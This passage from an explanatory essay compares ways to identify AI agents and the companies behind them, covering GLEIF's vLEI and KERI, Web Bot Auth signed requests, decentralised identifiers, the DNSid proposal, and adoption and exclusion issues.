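Issuing, checking and revoking vLEI credentials does not require a blockchain, as GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework ToIP* (2021) stated. GLEIF avoided one because, according to its undated presentation, most comparable identity systems store their keys on a shared ledger, so every participant has to use that ledger or support several.

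The vLEI relies instead on a protocol called KERI, which GLEIF (2023) described as "ledgerless". Each key holder keeps a log of its own key changes. A hash links each entry to the previous one, and witnesses sign the entries. Ubisecure, which sells identity services, explains that a checker can compare the copies held by several witnesses to see whether someone has altered or forked the log.

The current rules allow issuers to use a blockchain, but in practice none qualifies yet. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Technical Requirements Part 1* (2026) lets an issuer back its key log with either a pool of at least five witnesses or a ledger. However, GLEIF has to approve a method for each ledger, and the only method on its list, did:webs, publishes keys through ordinary websites. A blockchain would be involved in the purchase only if the hospital chose to pay with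 a token such as USDC.

The witness rules use the same overlap principle as those for transparency logs. In a pool of five, four must agree, and no more than three may be in the same country, on the same continent or with the same hosting company. A government with three of the five witnesses on its territory could not approve a false history by itself, but it could stop updates by shutting those witnesses down.

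These witnesses are less independent than the ones Valsorda uses, because GLEIF runs its own. They protect more against a break-in at one data centre than against GLEIF itself. To protect against the latter, GLEIF relies on copies elsewhere. Its rules require issuers to publish the pointer to GLEIF's root key log and require GLEIF to share it on LinkedIn and X. They also recommend, but do not require, that checkers use "watchers", outside computers that compare what they receive.

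KERI handles stolen keys better than an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet. The owner publishes the current key along with a hash of the next one. Someone who steals the current key can sign with it until the owner notices, but can't replace it and lock the owner out without also stealing the next key. At least two people at the issuer must sign a company credential, so a single dishonest employee can't create a false one.

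### Requests signed with a domain's key

Most websites want to know whether a program that claims to be a particular company's agent really is, but they don't need a visitor's legal name. The claim is hard to check because programs identify themselves with a line of text that any other program can copy, and many agents share the network addresses of the same cloud companies. Sites have a practical reason to check, since even honest automated traffic can be a burden. Galilee, Papper and Galloni report in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that Cloudflare sees billions of requests from well-behaved bots for pages that haven't changed.

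Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group took up in 2025, replaces the line of text with a signature:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a standard address on its own web domain.
2. The agent signs each request. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and the times at which the signature begins and expires, and a separate line says where to find the keys.
3. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the keys and checks the signature. It then admits the agent, charges it or turns it away.

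A dishonest site can't use the signature to pose as the agent elsewhere, because the signature is specific to that site. Someone who captured it could reuse it on the same site until it expired, unless the site kept track of one-time numbers.

A valid signature proves that whoever controls the domain's key sent the request. It doesn't show that the finance director approved a purchase, or which legal entity owns the domain. Card networks have started to provide some of this missing information. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on the same kind of signature, also lets a merchant see whether the agent is acting for a specific, authenticated customer, as Birch describes.

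### Decentralised identifiers with and without a blockchain

A decentralised identifier (DID) is an address that leads to a short document listing its owner's public keys. The first part of the address names the method for finding the document. Under did:web, the document is a file on a website, and under did:ethr, its information comes from a smart contract on Ethereum.

For an agent that already signs its requests, did:web adds little beyond a common format that credentials can refer to. Whoever buys the domain also gets the identifier, and did:web keeps no record of the previous owner's keys. The did:webs method fixes this by adding a KERI log.

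A blockchain-based method for decentralised identifiers (DIDs) also keeps the history of keys, and it doesn't depend on a domain registrar, which can suspend a name. However, the owner pays transaction fees and has to guard a wallet key. The agent numbers in ERC-8004 have much the same advantages and drawbacks. Like a wallet address, a DID doesn't show who owns it, so a buyer who wants to know the owner's name needs a credential from an issuer it trusts.

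### The project Vint Cerf joined

In July 2026 Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocols that connect the internet's networks, joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, a division of the domain registry company Identity Digital. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes the division's plan to give each agent a lasting identity tied to a domain name. Domain Name Wire (2026) lists five other advisers, including a former chief technology officer of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names.

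The DNSid design addresses who was responsible for an agent at some point in the past, a question Web Bot Auth leaves open. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, gives the example of an agent that signs a financial report and then shuts down. Months later, an auditor needs to know which company was behind the agent and whether its key was valid when it signed. By then the company may have sold the domain or taken down the keys.

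Under DNSid, each agent gets a domain name, such as billing-agent-acme.example. The company publishes a short signed record under that name, with pointers to the agent's keys, its current status and a log of its history. The first log entry needs signatures made with both the company's key and the agent's, so a company can't claim somebody else's agent. Later entries record new keys, revocation and retirement.

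Domain Name Wire reported in April that the system used blockchain technology. Ihsanullah's draft allows either a blockchain or a transparency log, as long as entries can only be added and the log supports proofs of what it contains. A witnessed log would meet these requirements, and the company could keep using its existing domain.

A privacy feature makes DNSid less useful for accountability. An agent's domain name can be a meaningless string, and finding out who registered it may take a request to the registrar or a legal process. An auditor investigating a false financial report would go to that trouble, but the hospital would not for a 40-cent translation. When a platform hosts agents for its users, DNSid also names the platform, not the user, as the responsible party.

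Ihsanullah, who works at Identity Digital, writes that the governance and privacy benefits are strongest when each agent has its own separately registered domain. Identity Digital (2026) says in its launch statement that it operates the world's largest portfolio of top-level domains (the endings of web addresses), so it would earn money from those registrations. But the draft also lets companies put agents under a domain they already own, at no extra charge.

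DNSid is also one of many proposals. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it planned to launch an Agent Name Service with similar aims, and Williams (2026) presented a survey the same month that lists about ten IETF proposals that depend on domain names. Ihsanullah's draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted, and it expires on December 31, 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

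### How widely people use each system

Organisations held more than 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026, after issuers added about 92,000 that quarter, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). Many of the records are out of date. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) gives an overall renewal rate of 57.1%, and *LEI Statistics*, from the issuer RapidLEI, reports that 62% had not lapsed as of October 2025, which suggests that about two million records are current.

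The LEI has many relying parties because financial regulators require it. Kech told Trade Treasury Payments that the LEI no longer has an adoption gap in capital markets. It is rare outside finance. Birch compares the total number of LEIs with the 625 million companies in one commercial database, or about one LEI for every 200 companies.

GLEIF's headline figures count LEIs, not vLEIs, and there seems to be no public total for vLEIs. Evidence of their use comes mostly from trials. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that the Bank for International Settlements used the vLEI in a prototype for sharing financial data across borders, and that commercial banks helped test it. Asset Servicing Times' *GLEIF qualifies TrustAsia as vLEI Issuer* reports that a newly approved issuer will explore using the credentials for signed PDFs and C2PA's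 content credentials.

Signed web requests are further along than the verifiable LEI. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Cloudflare and Amazon can check signatures for the sites they protect. GLEIF reports that Visa's protocol and Mastercard's equivalent have handled real payments since December 2025. There is no public count of the agents that sign or the sites that refuse unsigned requests. But a few large companies can check signatures for millions of sites, much as browsers do the checking for Certificate Transparency.

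That also gives those companies power over which agents get access. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, but a small developer's valid signature won't help much if Cloudflare treats the agent as unknown and blocks it by default.

### Who is left out, and what a valid identity doesn't show

An LEI commonly costs $50 to $100 a year, depending on the issuer, and a vLEI costs extra. The hospital would hardly notice the expense, but someone who sells translations for 40 cents each would need 150 sales to cover a $60 fee.

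Many sellers are not eligible for an LEI. The system accepts sole traders, but not private individuals or volunteer groups with no legal form. Birch describes planned company credentials in the European Union and Britain that could reach more small firms, but these are also for businesses.

The chain of credentials is also only as reliable as the issuer's checks. Birch says that if an issuer accepts a shell company's paperwork, the agent's credential becomes "a well-signed statement about nobody". Blockchains have a similar weakness, called the oracle problem, because they can't verify that the outside information they record is true.

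A company with a valid identity can still deliver bad work. Ihsanullah's draft explicitly leaves it to others to judge whether a company is trustworthy. The identity helps afterwards, because the buyer has someone to sue and a company that cheats can't escape its record as easily as it could by opening a new wallet. A fraudster with a network of shell companies would find it easier to escape its record than an honest firm would.

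An open registry such as ERC-8004 is still the better choice for people the other systems exclude. They include developers who need to stay anonymous, informal groups that want a shared identity no member's registrar can cancel, and people whom issuers or registrars refuse because of sanctions or political pressure. It also suits smart contracts that have to read an identity without an oracle. Fewer people are excluded than supporters suggest, because a domain name is enough for signing requests and costs roughly $10 to $20 a year.

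Buyers have less reason to prefer an open registry, and the many inactive registrations and suspect reviews in ERC-8004 give them some reason to avoid it. The hospital could sensibly buy a 40-cent translation from an agent it can't identify if the money is held in escrow, because it would never go to court over 40 cents. For $1,800 worth of dressings, it should buy only from a company it can identify.
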